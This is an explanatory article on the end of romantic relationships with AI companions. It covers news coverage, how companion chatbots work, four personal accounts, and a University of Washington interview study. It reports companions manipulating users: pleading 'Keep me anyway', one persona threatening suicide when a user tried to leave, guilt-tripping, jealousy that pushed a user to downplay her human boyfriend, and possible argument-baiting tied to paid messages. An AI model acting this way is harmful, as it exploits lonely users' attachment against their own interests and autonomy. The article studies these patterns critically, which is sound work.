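# AI breakups: the evidence on what happens when romantic relationships with chatbots end

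## What was reported in November 2026, and how AI romance works

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for an ongoing personal relationship. Some chatbots, such as Replika, Nomi and Character.AI, are built for this, but people also form such relationships with general assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An AI breakup is the end of such a relationship when the user regards it as romantic, whoever or whatever ended it. Earlier news coverage of AI breakups was mostly about companies altering or shutting down a product. In November 2026 the coverage turned to people who had tried to end the relationship themselves, and to how the chatbots replied.

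On 23 November the news site International Business Times UK (IBTimes UK) published Audrey Liza M. Nolasco's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* (2026). According to the site's summary, breakups with AI partners leave users devastated, chatbots reportedly beg them to stay, and one chatbot threatened suicide. All three claims come from two earlier works, a Guardian feature by David Allegretti and a September 2026 University of Washington preprint, a study made public before a journal or conference had reviewed it.

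### Where the three claims come from

Allegretti's feature is available second-hand in two places. Tech Times UK drew on it, with quotations in English, in *'I Was Shaking and Crying'* (2026), published a few hours before the IBTimes article. Five days later InoSMI, a Russian site that translates the foreign press, ran it in Russian as *"Не удаляй меня!"* ("Don't delete me!", 2026).

The accounts of devastation come from the people Allegretti interviewed. The IBTimes headline about shaking, crying and struggling to breathe quotes Martin, a man in his fifties in Denmark who broke off a relationship with a chatbot character called Quinn. In the fuller quotation in Tech Times UK, he describes "having trouble settling my breathing", which is a little less alarming. InoSMI's page title has the stronger version in Russian, so the rewording probably began with the Guardian's own headline. The Tech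 Times headline wrongly attributes the words to a woman, though the article's first paragraph correctly describes a man in Denmark, and a woman with a different story appears later. None of this casts doubt on Martin's distress. But the headline refers to "people" without indicating how common such distress is, and interviews with a handful of people who agreed to talk to a journalist can only show that it happens.

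The reports of begging have two sources. When Martin tried to explain why he was leaving, the replies in Quinn's name included "Keep me anyway", and Martin told the Guardian that part of his brain took this as someone he loved begging him not to go. The other source is the preprint, Chen and Hiniker (2026), *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, for which the researchers interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. In the abstract, they describe companions "begging for users' love", which isn't quite the same as begging them to stay. They later describe companions begging users to stay, but the only such plea they quote comes from one persona, in the same message as the suicide threat. So the second and third claims rely on the same evidence more than a reader of the news summary would think.

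The suicide threat rests on one participant's account. She was 21 and had spent between three and six months with a character on Character.AI. Another user had modelled him on a possessive, mentally ill character from a book she did not know. She said that when she wanted to break up, he replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." IBTimes UK and Tech Times UK both correctly reported a single case, which Tech Times UK called "one reported case". In InoSMI's Russian translation, AI companions threaten suicide when users propose to end the relationship. Either Allegretti or his translator turned one persona into several, and readers of that version would mistake a single incident for a documented pattern.

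### How a chatbot plays a partner

Every AI companion of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. The model plays the persona, the named character the user talks to. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model one long text. A description of the character usually comes near the top: name, age, temperament, history, and manner of speaking. The text also includes the company's standing instructions, which the user normally never sees, followed by notes saved from earlier conversations, the recent conversation, and the new message. The model then produces a plausible next reply for that character. This process repeats with each message, and in between there is nothing that waits for the user or misses them.

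This explains much of what users report. If the description makes a character jealous and possessive, the model becomes likely to write jealous and possessive lines, and a character like that in a novel might well threaten self-harm when a partner leaves. The young woman on Character.AI had first met her companion as a gentleman and had no way of knowing what its description said. Her account alone can't show how much of the threat came from the description and how much from the model's training or the company's instructions.

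The conversation so far affects the replies as much as the description does. Months of endearments in a chat log make more endearments likely, and an app that stores facts about the user can bring them up unprompted. One 23-year-old told Chen and Hiniker that her companion would suddenly mention a small detail from days before, which made her feel he cared. But a model can take in only so much text at once, so in a long relationship the early messages drop out unless the software has saved a note of them. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), Chen and Hiniker's other paper on the same 16 people, describes a young man with a ChatGPT partner who didn't bother telling his companion about an argument with his mother, because the companion kept forgetting things and he would have had to explain everything from the start. An 18-year-old who used DeepSeek, a Chinese general assistant, one day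 found part of her conversation missing, and after an update she couldn't open the chat at all.

The model can also change while the description and saved notes stay the same. A student on the Chinese app Maoxiang wondered after each update whether her companion was still himself or "just another AI model that had inherited these memories". The second possibility is roughly what happens technically. Users can also move a persona's memories and quirks from one company's model to another's. The Guardian reported in February 2026 that users of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model OpenAI was about to retire, could do this with Claude, but that they thought nothing compared with the original.

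Companion apps add features to this core that make the persona easier to picture and harder to forget. The relationship researchers Marigold and Logel (2026) describe trying a companion themselves in *I created an AI boyfriend. He was charming — and deeply troubling*. With her husband's approval, Denise Marigold bought a Replika Pro subscription, picked the avatar of an attractive middle-aged man and named him Nate. Replika can also project the companion into the user's room through the phone's camera. Nomi supplies lifelike photographs. Kindroid's characters wave, and their mouths move when they talk. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants gave this as his reason for going back after he had decided to quit. On an app called Nika AI, the companion produces a journal entry about how it "felt" once a conversation passes fifty exchanges.

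The software can start conversations through notifications. A 21-year-old in the study was visiting her human boyfriend when her phone showed messages from her Character.AI companion asking where she was and why she was with someone else.

Free accounts usually limit messages, and users can pay to raise the limit or unlock something more intimate. According to *Replika*, the Mozilla Foundation's consumer review of that app, the paid version included sexting until early 2023. The 23-year-old mentioned above used an app called BIMOBIMO, which gave her a fixed number of free messages a day. She noticed that quarrels with her companion used them up fast, "and then you have to pay for more". Such quarrels can make money for a company even if nobody planned them. Companies in this market also tend to measure engagement, meaning how long and how often people use the product, and arguments produce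 a lot of messages.

General assistants have few of these features, but people fall in love with them anyway. Six of the 16 people in the Washington study had partners on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok. Often people weren't looking for a partner. Tait (2026) interviewed Vera, a 44-year-old in Massachusetts, for *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*. Vera began using AI in 2023 to work out the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she and a customised Claude persona, Theodore, had declared their love. "It just kind of happened," she said. In a case from the Washington study, Claude wrote an essay for a young woman and added thanks to "my human partner" at the end. When she asked what that meant, Claude asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes.

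*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), a paper on how people manage such attachments, attributes part of the attraction to the way every assistant writes "I", answers at once and simulates inner states. In a four-week study of 72 ChatGPT-4o users, Lisa Mühl and the social psychologist Jessica Szczuka found that the chatbot sometimes initiated intimate exchanges even without a prompt about relationships, Tech Times UK reported. The DeepSeek user, by contrast, confessed her feelings first. For three or four days the chatbot gently refused her, saying things like she should love someone in the real world, but she persisted until its answer changed.

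A general assistant can cost as much as a companion app, or more. Ayrin, the woman in The New York Times' *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (2025), reached the free message limit almost immediately while talking to Leo, her ChatGPT persona. She moved to a $20 monthly plan, but its limit of around 30 messages an hour was still too low for her, and she later paid $200 a month.

### Three ways it ends

In the simplest ending, the user decides to stop and deletes the app or the chat, or just no longer writes. Ayrin made new friends in an online group, kept meaning to go back and tell Leo about them, and never did. Oman Observer's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* says they "just stopped talking", though she kept paying for the account. A participant in the Washington study who had turned to Character.AI after a human breakup deleted the app about two months later, because she was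 seeing her friends again and no longer needed the distraction. Quiet endings like these are unlikely to make headlines, but they are part of the evidence, alongside Martin's story.

Leaving a relationship is also different from ending a conversation. People say goodnight to a chatbot every day intending to come back, so a reply that makes it awkward to log off is not the same as resistance to a breakup. The two are easy to confuse because experimenters can count responses to goodbye messages far more easily than they can study real breakups.

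Users sometimes return after a breakup. Chen and Hiniker found that seven of the 16 people in the study had gone through some kind of breakup, and five of those seven later went back. The persona is usually as the user left it and, unlike a human ex, doesn't have to agree to get back together. One woman reopened Replika several years after deleting it to look up her old chats for the researchers, and the companion greeted her by saying it had missed her.

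An imposed ending comes from the company, or from a court or regulator acting on it, and the user has usually done nothing to cause it and did not want anything to change. The product may close, the model behind it may be retired, or an update may change the persona so much that the user no longer recognises it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a paper on how such products could end more safely, lists several examples: Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023, the closure of the Soulmate app some months later, and Character.AI's ban on minors. Replika restored the sexual content after users protested. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice, is another example. Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in mid-October 2026 may be one too. According to InoSMI's translation, it left users on Reddit despairing at the thought of losing their characters.

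The third kind happens inside the story. The persona "leaves" or "cheats", and the user experiences this as the partner's doing. A former clinical psychologist in Lisbon ended a two-year relationship with a Nomi persona after he took up with another woman, also a persona, in a group chat in front of their mutual friends. On BIMOBIMO, the companion would angrily "block" the user after a quarrel, and she had to win him back. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding it should, because a model will sometimes continue a romance the way romances in its training text go, with jealousy and betrayal. A group chat adds a second character with whom the persona can be unfaithful. The user's own part can also be larger than it seems. Aya, a woman in Japan, had her ChatGPT persona Ren write the instructions for a second persona, Mia, and those instructions encouraged Mia to pursue him. When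 Mia showed interest, the reply in Ren's name expressed a desire to get closer, and Aya was hurt.

A real case can be of more than one kind. When Anthropic, the company behind Claude, tightens its safety rules, the user sees a partner who has gone cold, with no notice that anything has ended. This happened to a 23-year-old in the Washington study. Her Claude companion had promised to love her forever, but after an update it declined intimate conversation and could no longer make that promise. They argued about whether it had been dishonest. Cybernetic Forests' newsletter piece *ChatGPT Breakup Mixtape*, whose author made songs out of messages like these, attributes their odd tone to the combination of the company's aloof instructions and the very personal chat history the model works from. The result is a refusal on the company's behalf in the voice of someone the user knows. Most participants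 in the Washington study nonetheless blamed the company or the regulators rather than the companion.

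## Personal accounts of breakups with AI partners

Most of the alarm in the November headlines came from the story of one man, Martin. David Allegretti's Guardian feature also described two women who were hurt by a chatbot persona's infidelity. The New York Times had earlier followed a fourth person, Ayrin, whose relationship ended quietly.

### Four endings

Martin lives in central Jutland and works in IT. In InoSMI's translation, he says he has a good technical understanding of AI and language models. He met Quinn on Perchance, an online role-play platform, where he had gone for what he saw as an interactive action story. The story gradually became tender. With Quinn he could stop being strong for a while, which he rarely allowed himself to do elsewhere. He told the Guardian he could be vulnerable "precisely because" he thought Quinn was only a chatbot, and therefore safe.

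Martin is also married, to a man he loves. The marriage allows some physical openness, but he regards emotional fidelity as almost sacred, and he felt guilty about his marriage even though Quinn was software. If anything, that made the situation harder to think about, because it fitted no category he had. He was ashamed of having fallen for an AI. He also felt strongly that what had happened to him should not have happened.

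Martin worried about what the relationship was doing to him, so he decided to end it and tried to explain why in the chat. According to Tech Times UK, the replies in Quinn's name included "Love me anyway", "Keep me anyway" and "Does it matter if I'm real?" When he questioned whether carrying on was healthy, the reply was "F*** healthy." He said his analytical mind could label all of this "generated text" while another part of his brain was experiencing "Someone I love is begging me not to leave." Afterwards his heart beat so hard that he could see his shirt moving. He shook and cried, had trouble settling his breathing, slept badly and kept replaying what had happened. VnExpress' *Đau khổ vì chia tay 'người yêu AI'* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of the feature, places these symptoms after he deleted the chat.

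Raffaele Ciriello, who studies AI companionship at the University of Sydney, warned against treating such replies as evidence that a chatbot intends to keep anyone from leaving, but added that the hurt is still real.

Sónia Veenstra, a 48-year-old former clinical psychologist from Lisbon, spent two years with Steve, a persona on Nomi. Steve was at first a witty friend. Later they messaged every morning, had calls during the day and talked late about her work and hobbies and his fondness for cats, forests and beaches. They also imagined trips to faraway places together. Then Steve took up with another persona in a group chat, in front of their mutual friends. VnExpress reports that Veenstra felt he had broken a commitment to monogamy, and that his repeated apologies did not change her mind. She told the Guardian that she cried real tears. She found the grief and the sudden loss of a shared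 way of life as heavy as at the end of any "biological" relationship. A few months later she was talking for hours with another Nomi persona, Shawn, and the two became a couple.

Aya, who is in her thirties and lives in Japan, had a relationship with Ren, a ChatGPT persona, that lasted close to a year. She created a second persona, Mia, and had Mia pursue Ren, partly to test whether he would stay exclusive. She was hurt when the reply in his name welcomed the advance.

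This was a weak test of fidelity, because a language model has no lasting commitment to one user that a rival could tempt it to break. Aya had asked for the flirtation, and the model continued it. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message sent again might well have produced a loyal reply. Aya took a single reply as showing what Ren was like, which would be reasonable with a human partner.

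Ayrin was 28, married, and spending up to 56 hours a week with Leo, her ChatGPT partner, when Hill (2025) first profiled her for The New York Times (reprinted in the NZ Herald). ChatGPT could retain only about 30,000 words of a conversation, so each time she reached the limit she had to start a new version of Leo, who knew the broad outline of their relationship but none of the details. By January 2025 she was on version 20. According to the profile, she grieved and cried with friends each time as if after a breakup, then stayed off ChatGPT for a few days.

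That same month she noticed that Leo had begun agreeing with everything she said. She had valued him partly because he could tell her when she was wrong, and she no longer trusted his advice. Keeping him up to date started to feel like "a chore", according to the Oman Observer's reprint of Hill's follow-up. Meanwhile her group chat with friends from MyBoyfriendIsAI, the Reddit community she had founded, was active around the clock. By the end of March she was barely using ChatGPT. She realised that she was developing feelings for one of those friends, a man she calls SJ, who also had an AI partner, and she told her husband she wanted a divorce. In June she cancelled her subscription.

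Ayrin probably left her chatbot, Leo, partly because of SJ, but in Hill's account the irritating update and the new friends come first, and Ayrin herself said that "a lot of things were happening at once". She cried each time the memory limit cut a version of Leo short while she still wanted him. By March she had mostly lost interest, and the follow-up mentions no tears when she stopped for good. The strength of an attachment at its height may therefore be a poor guide to how much its end will hurt, at least when the user has had time to lose interest.

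Ayrin also never told ChatGPT she was leaving, and because it normally writes only in reply, it had no occasion to plead with her to stay. Martin explained himself, as a considerate person would, and each explanation gave the model another message to answer in character.

### Why knowing it is software does not prevent the pain

None of the four mistook a persona for a human being, and Martin could have explained roughly how Quinn's lines were generated. Jessica Szczuka of the University of Duisburg-Essen, whom Allegretti interviewed, thinks the explanation for their responses to the personas starts with language. People have long formed relationships through social media, online games and dating apps, mainly by using natural language, and AI companions use it too. Until recently, natural language was a very reliable sign of a social being. Szczuka said people are disposed to interpret it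 that way, and that knowing there is no living person behind the persona does not necessarily override that response.

The classic evidence that people can respond to machines in ways that contradict their beliefs about them is much older than these chatbots. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), the communication researchers Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon reviewed experiments with ordinary desktop computers. In one, people rated a computer's performance after a session with it. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used a different computer or a paper form, much as people are kinder about a colleague to the colleague's face. In another, people revealed more about themselves to a computer that had first presented information about itself, such as that users rarely needed its full speed. The participants were experienced computer users who denied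 that they would ever be polite to a machine.

Nass and Moon argued that a few cues, such as words on a screen and turn-taking, triggered a familiar social habit, which participants followed without checking whether it suited the situation. They called this "mindlessness". They did not conclude that the participants secretly believed computers were people.

The experiments make it unsurprising that Martin responded socially to generated text, but they don't explain why he responded so strongly. A pounding heart is a much stronger reaction than a polite rating. "Mindless" is also an odd word for Martin, who was thinking hard about what Quinn was during the exchange.

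The psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver proposed in 1988 that closeness grows when one person reveals something that matters and then feels that the other understands, values and cares for them. Psychologists call this feeling perceived responsiveness. A chatbot that picks up on what someone has just confided and answers warmly at any hour can produce this feeling, whether or not it understands or cares.

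Martin's account fits this well, and it gives reason to doubt that more technical knowledge would have protected him. Because he thought of Quinn as only a chatbot, opening up seemed to carry no risk, so he did, and the replies were tender. Since that knowledge helped the attachment form, it would be odd to expect it to dissolve the attachment after weeks or months of tenderness. Ayrin likewise said that with Leo there was "the feeling of no judgment", whereas with SJ she worries about saying something that will make him think less of her. Her disappointment with the over-agreeable Leo fits too, because approval from a partner who approves of everything is no longer a sign of having been understood.

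Knowing that a reply comes from software seems to weaken the feeling of being heard without removing it. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported in 2024 that AI-written responses to people's descriptions of their situations made them feel more heard than human-written ones did, but that people felt less heard when they learned that a response came from an AI. Those people were reacting to single messages from a stranger, so the finding tells us little about someone who has been confiding in the same persona for two years.

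Part of the loss is the loss of a daily routine, whatever the person believed about the persona. Veenstra had a message to answer every morning and someone to talk to at night. At her peak, Ayrin spent more hours with Leo than most people spend at work. Losing any routine that takes up so much time leaves a gap in the day, and Veenstra's remark about a vanished way of life seems to refer to this.

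People grieving an AI partner may struggle to find someone to tell. In 1989 the grief researcher Kenneth Doka introduced the term "disenfranchised grief" for losses that people cannot openly acknowledge or mourn, or for which others offer no support. One common reason is that others do not recognise the relationship. The former lover of a married person may have no place at the funeral, and people who lose a pet may hear that they can always get another one. People may respond to an AI breakup in a similar way, since the persona was never alive and a new one takes a few minutes to set up. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot*, users who lose companions to updates and shutdowns report a lack of closure and grief comparable to losing a person.

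Martin was grieving for something many people would laugh at. The relationship was also an emotional affair, so the person he would normally turn to was the one he felt he had wronged. Ayrin could cry with friends who also had AI partners. Their company may have made her losses easier to bear, but nobody measured this in either case, and her losses differed from his in other ways.

### Mourning a story

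A sceptic might accept that these users are distressed but object to calling it grief for a partner, because they are mourning a story they helped to write. There is plenty of evidence for this view. Ayrin created Leo with a few lines telling ChatGPT to respond as her boyfriend and to be "dominant, possessive and protective". *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, which combined 13 interviews and 43 survey responses with more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, treats this kind of steering as an ordinary part of such relationships. Aya went further and arranged the plot in which Ren was unfaithful.

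This view also makes the puzzle about knowledge much smaller. Readers can cry over Anna Karenina while knowing she never existed. When Friends ended in 2004, the communication researchers Keren Eyal and Jonathan Cohen surveyed students about losing their favourite character. The strongest predictor of distress was how intense the student's one-sided relationship with that character had been. Those characters had never addressed the students, so it is not very surprising that people miss a chatbot character that wrote to them every morning.

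Martin's case is a good test because, on paper, he fits the sceptic's description better than anyone. He went to a role-play site for an action story in which Quinn was a character, and he wrote half the dialogue. The breakup also reads like fiction. Quinn's line "F*** healthy" would suit a reckless lover in the last chapter of a story, and the model presumably produced it because it was trained on many such chapters.

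But Martin was really about to delete the chat, and Quinn, unlike a character in a novel, discussed it with him. In InoSMI's version, Quinn's first plea was for Martin to love him anyway and not delete him. Martin said the prospect of deletion felt like tearing out his own heart.

He was also an author with limited control. He wanted a scene in which he explained himself and left, but Quinn argued. "A story he wrote" would be the wrong description, because the model wrote the part he didn't want. This doesn't show that Quinn was more than a character, since co-writing with a human can go the same way. Similarly, the participant in Chen and Hiniker's study whose companion threatened suicide had only suggested ending the relationship.

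Martin's guilt is some evidence that he was doing more than enjoying a story, but people also feel guilty about fantasies, and his standard of emotional fidelity was strict. Veenstra's behaviour is harder for the sceptic to explain. If Steve's infidelity was a plot twist, she could have declared that the evening never happened or started a new conversation without it, but she treated it as something he had done. The sceptic can correctly reply that people who role-play together often feel bound by what has already happened in the game. But when someone feels unable to change their own story and leaves because of it, the story already has many of the effects of a relationship.

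The sceptic seems to be right about where Quinn's words came from and how Martin got involved. But describing Martin as "mourning a story" leaves out part of what he lost. For a time he had somewhere he could stop being strong. Whatever Quinn was, that was part of his own life in Jutland, and it ended when he deleted the chat.

### How much four cases can show

Martin's account, if honest, shows that someone who understands language models can still suffer over losing one. Reactions also varied: one person lost sleep and replayed conversations, another felt betrayed, and a third gradually lost interest. Researchers designing a questionnaire on AI breakups would benefit from reading these accounts first.

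Personal accounts can't show how common these experiences are, because nobody has counted the people who deleted a companion and felt fine. They also can't establish why someone reacted as they did. Quinn's pleading is an obvious possible cause of Martin's symptoms, but around the same time he was also hurting over his marriage, ashamed, and losing a source of comfort. He might have shaken and cried just as much if Quinn's last reply had been a gracious goodbye. Comparing him with Ayrin doesn't help, since the two differ in almost everything else. Measuring the effect of the pleading would require studying many people leaving similar companions, only some of which pleaded.

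The choice of cases adds a further problem. Journalists look for striking or new stories, and only some of the people they approach will talk. The Boston Globe was unusually open about how it chose its award-finalist feature on Lonnie DiNello, a New England woman with a whole family of AI characters. In the entry, Online Journalism Awards' *She was lonely and depressed. Her 'beautiful little AI family' changed everything*, the newsroom says it had heard about people's connections with chatbots but had seen nothing about a full "family". Most stories seemed to present the negative side, and the team wondered whether there was a more nuanced one to tell. The feature helps balance the tone of the coverage, but the Globe still selected it as an exception, so averaging the gloomy and hopeful features would not show how common either experience is.

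Ayrin's case is a partial exception. Hill chose her in 2024 or early 2025 for the intensity of her romance, before anyone knew how it would end, whereas Martin, Veenstra and Aya were included in a feature about breakups because of their endings. Ayrin's ending, the only one that no journalist picked for its drama, was also the least dramatic of the four. A single case could easily have gone the other way, but this is what one would expect if most endings were quiet and journalists seldom heard about them.

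## Interviews and diaries: the study behind the begging and the suicide threat

For the University of Washington study, Chen and Hiniker recruited people who had dated a chatbot at some point between the ages of 18 and 25, whether or not the relationship had ended, and asked them to tell the story from the beginning. The researchers' table lists ten of the 16 relationships as ongoing and six as ended. Because the study covers relationships that faded after exams or continued, as well as the dramatic endings, it is a useful check on the press accounts. IBTimes UK and others took their reports of the suicide threat from this study.

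### How the study worked

The researchers found their 16 participants through Reddit, the Chinese social network RedNote and Discord groups about companion apps, and by writing to people who had spoken publicly about an AI relationship. They interviewed each participant by video in the spring or summer of 2026, for an average of 66 minutes.

For the diary part, participants could spend a week after the interview going back through their old chats and posting screenshots on an online board, rather than writing daily entries. Thirteen prompts covered moments such as the start of the relationship, everyday routines and conversations with tension. Participants chose what to share and could blur anything they liked. Twelve people posted screenshots, a thirteenth handed over a full chat log instead, and three did only the interview.

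The interview came first, so people could get to know the researcher before deciding whether to share something so private. This probably produced material that a less personal approach would have missed. But the method can't show how often anything happened, because people asked for a tense conversation will usually provide one, even if their relationship was almost always pleasant.

Chen and Hiniker describe their analysis as inductive, meaning that they drew the themes from the material rather than from a framework chosen in advance. But they also say that certain concepts, including deceptive design, guided their reading. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a workshop paper that Hiniker, Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, defines the central concept in the same words as the September preprint and illustrates it partly with quotations evidently from the same interviews.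 So the researchers probably had a good idea of what they were looking for before they had finished collecting data. The quotations are still genuine, but it is less surprising that so many of them fit the concept.

### How the companions behaved

The preprint sorts the companions' behaviour into three groups: manufacturing intimacy, fostering co-dependency and violating boundaries.

Manufacturing intimacy includes pushing a relationship forward faster than the user has asked. A 22-year-old man who was not yet in a romance with his ChatGPT persona set up a scene in which the two slept in separate rooms. In the reply, she ran over and climbed into his bed, and the story then jumped to the next morning, when he woke to find her there.

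It also includes talking as though the persona lived in the user's world. The student on Maoxiang, lonely while travelling, sent her companion a photo of where she was, and he recommended a Hunan restaurant nearby. When she later found the restaurant and asked how he had known about it, he said he had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She knew he had made this up, but for a moment she no longer felt alone.

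That story seems fairly harmless, and she understood what was going on. DeepSeek told an 18-year-old that she didn't need to believe in its existence because it was "simply the truth", which is harder to defend.

The researchers describe companions that seemed to need looking after, which they classify as co-dependency. A 24-year-old in the Brazilian countryside told his ChatGPT partner that he was tired of studying and asked how she was. She said she was okay, but that his remark had made her wonder whether he would stop talking to her once his life improved. He asked what was worrying her, and the conversation shifted from his studying to her feelings. When the Maoxiang student told her companion in the morning that she loved him, he would ask again and again whether she meant it, even though she kept swearing that she did.

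This is the closest match in the preprint's results to the "begging for users' love" in its abstract. Hiniker and colleagues also describe an interviewee whose companion would say "Don't abandon me" or "Please don't forget me" during a cheerful conversation, for no obvious reason. Sometimes the interviewee comforted her, and sometimes they pressed the button that generates a different reply, then felt bad, as if they had erased what she had said. So more than one companion in this research pleaded with its user, but the pleas came during ordinary chats, when nobody was trying to leave. The November headlines did not make that clear.

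The researchers also count "endless coaxing" as a way of fostering dependence. When a 19-year-old told his Grok companion that her words had cheered him up, she asked for more detail about the feeling and offered to sweet-talk him for a while. Other examples are weaker. The Brazilian man's companion told him to enjoy his day and said she wanted to hear about it that night, as many human partners do.

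The examples of violated boundaries are more serious. One 21-year-old on Character.AI began calling her human boyfriend her "boy best friend" because her companion reacted less jealously to that. The Maoxiang student complained that her companion turned every subject towards sex. When they argued about it, he told her that sexuality was part of his nature. In a role-played lecture where he was the professor, he became fixated on a male student sitting next to her while she was trying to follow the material.

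Quarrels like this could also cost money. The BIMOBIMO user's story of using up her free messages during arguments is the study's most concrete link between a companion's bad behaviour and a company's income. The preprint attributes this link to "other participants" but quotes only her. Hiniker and colleagues put it more strongly, describing chatbots that bait users into arguments and then erect paywalls. But by the user's account, the app gave her a certain number of free messages each day whatever they talked about, and arguing used them up sooner, as a long and happy conversation would have.

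If the app provokes quarrels for profit, they might be more common on free accounts than on unlimited ones, or tend to start when few messages are left. Researchers could test for both patterns. One user's recollection is a good reason to do so, but it can't settle the question.

### The suicide threat

The woman who received the threat had discovered Character.AI through a TikTok video of someone else's chat. At first she talked to her companion for about two hours a day. Later she talked to him from when she woke up until she fell asleep, skipped classes and stopped studying for exams. He played a multimillionaire chief executive with a sports car and a mansion. In their role-play, he brought home earrings and shoes for her and, in a scene at a playground, more or less proposed. She felt that he really listened when she had doubts or worries.

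He also told her that she looked like an idiot and was overreacting. When she mentioned that she planned to wear a dress to a party, he told her to wear something else because the dress would attract attention. Eventually she could no longer stand his possessiveness and wanted to break up. He begged her not to leave, then threatened to kill himself if she did.

"That scared me a lot," she told the researchers. She knew he was not a real person, but suicide was a serious topic for her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Her fear is the best-supported part of the story because she was describing her own feelings. The table lists the relationship as over, so the threat did not make her stay permanently. The preprint does not include her reply or how soon she left.

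The exact wording of the threat is less certain. She shared some chat excerpts, but the preprint presents the words as part of her account and doesn't cite a screenshot of them. Elsewhere, the project's quotations have changed between papers. In June, Hiniker and colleagues described a woman whose companion had told her that giving up was not a weakness. They quoted her as concluding that she was protecting herself whenever she backed down, and that this was smart. In the September preprint, the companion says almost the same sentence to her. The difference matters because it affects whether the chatbot gave her this advice or she worked it out for herself. Translation or editing may explain the change.

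There is no sign that anything similar happened to the suicide threat, which would be hard to misremember. Still, it is better to treat the words as a frightened person's honest recollection than as a chat log.

The persona's origin matters at least as much as the wording. Another user had based the persona on a possessive, mentally ill character from a book the participant didn't know, and she told Chen and Hiniker that she would never be in a relationship with someone like that. A reader who had sought out that character might have seen the same line as good writing.

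At least three things could have contributed to the threat. The persona's author may have described him as suicidal, or only as jealous. The model may have added the rest from the many possessive lovers in its training text, or from the book itself if the training text included it. Character.AI also published the persona and did not block the line. Finding out how much each contributed would require the character's description and the full chat. Researchers could then test the same persona on other models and a milder persona on the same model, repeating the breakup many times with each.

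The woman thought companies should filter what their bots say, which is reasonable wherever the threat came from. A company can be at fault for letting a dangerous character reach someone who had no warning, even if nobody there wrote or wanted the threat. But that is a different accusation from designing a product to threaten people who leave. The preprint blurs the two when it lists the threat among designs that "sought to break down the boundaries" set by users.

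### Whether companions are "designed to" hold on

Designers call an interface a deceptive pattern, or dark pattern, when it gets people to act against their own interests. A shopping site may show a countdown timer to hurry a purchase, or add an extra to the basket in the hope that the customer won't remove it. The relationship-based deceptive patterns that Chen and Hiniker describe exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users act in ways that benefit the product rather than themselves.

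Some examples are older than generative AI. A pop-up may make the user feel guilty for declining an offer, or a character in a children's app may urge the child to take some action. For chatbots, Hiniker and colleagues list seven types:

- baiting users into arguments
- isolating them from other people
- manufacturing intimacy
- endlessly coaxing them to continue
- asking to be cared for
- validating them excessively
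- gaslighting, or making them doubt their own judgement

Besides the romance interviews, they used the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and transcripts in which a researcher tried out various Character.AI personas. In one exchange they quote, a user worried about getting into trouble for missing a nine o'clock curfew, and a romantic companion replied that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt.

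The concept adds something to the older examples, because noticing this kind of pattern may not protect people much. A customer who notices an extra item in the basket can remove it without hesitation. The person who pressed the button for a different reply knew that the pleading was software output, but still felt guilty about discarding it.

The definition is less clear about intention. "Exploit" suggests a deliberate act, but Hiniker and colleagues also expect that future patterns could emerge unintentionally, as by-products of training a model to make money. It therefore seems best to read the definition as being about effects. A full example would then need evidence that the behaviour changed what the user did, that the product gained, and that the user lost out. The BIMOBIMO quarrels come close. For many of the other examples, there is little evidence that the product gained, and much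 of the workshop paper's discussion of money concerns what companies could charge for in future.

In the preprint's conclusion, however, Chen and Hiniker write that companions across platforms "are designed to hold on tightly to their users". This is a claim about why the companions behave this way, but chat excerpts and interviews mostly show only how they behave.

The claim is fair for some features. A language model cannot send a notification to someone's phone unless a company has built a system for it, and the same is true of message limits, paid upgrades and avatars that wave. Companies chose to add these features, presumably with the business in mind, but a company that decided to send notifications did not necessarily decide that they should sound jealous.

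The text of a reply can reflect the company's instructions, the model's training, the persona's author or the user's own earlier messages, and a screenshot doesn't show which. For example, the man whose companion climbed into his bed had written a scene about bedrooms. The source of the follow-up questions is also unclear. Hiniker and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude also ended answers to ordinary requests with offers of more, including more ways to cook potatoes, so the habit probably wasn't designed to keep people from leaving a romantic relationship. It might come from training that rewards long conversations or answers people find helpful.

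Some of the best evidence against the claim comes from the same participants. Besides DeepSeek's days of gentle refusals and the Claude companion that stopped making promises, Chen and Hiniker report that the Brazilian man's ChatGPT partner sometimes reminded him that she was an AI. They describe such reminders as a feature meant to reduce addictive use, but he hated them. The same companion had told him she was worried he would stop talking to her, so one product both drew him in and pushed him away. A Replika companion told its user that it might be good for her to go out and talk to people, though it added that she could always come back.

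In another case, the companion let the user go too easily. The BIMOBIMO user was angry with her AI boyfriend one evening and told him she was going to bed, wanting him to notice that something was wrong. He said goodnight, which upset her even more. If the app was built above all to keep her talking, it missed an easy chance to do so.

Chen and Hiniker could answer that design includes whatever a company chooses to leave in place. Companies test their products and watch how people use them, so if companions guilt-trip users for years and the company does nothing, it has made a choice, whoever wrote the first guilt-tripping line. This seems right and is probably the best reading of "designed to". But it assumes that the behaviour is common and that the company knows about it, and 16 people's selected memories and screenshots can't establish either. To show that a company intended to keep people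 from leaving, researchers would need company documents, such as the instructions given to the model, records of what its training rewarded, or internal tests of what brings users back. The researchers' first recommendation, that companions should let people leave, holds whatever those documents show.

The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and that a few participants had posted publicly about their relationships, so they may have been heavier users than most. The researchers also saw only small parts of most chat histories. Shame may have affected who volunteered and what they were willing to describe. Its effect on the results is hard to predict, since embarrassment could hide the worst experiences while enthusiasm brings in the happiest users. The effect of the recruiting is easier to predict, because people who deleted a companion app after a month and forgot about it are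 unlikely to be reading a Discord group about such apps.

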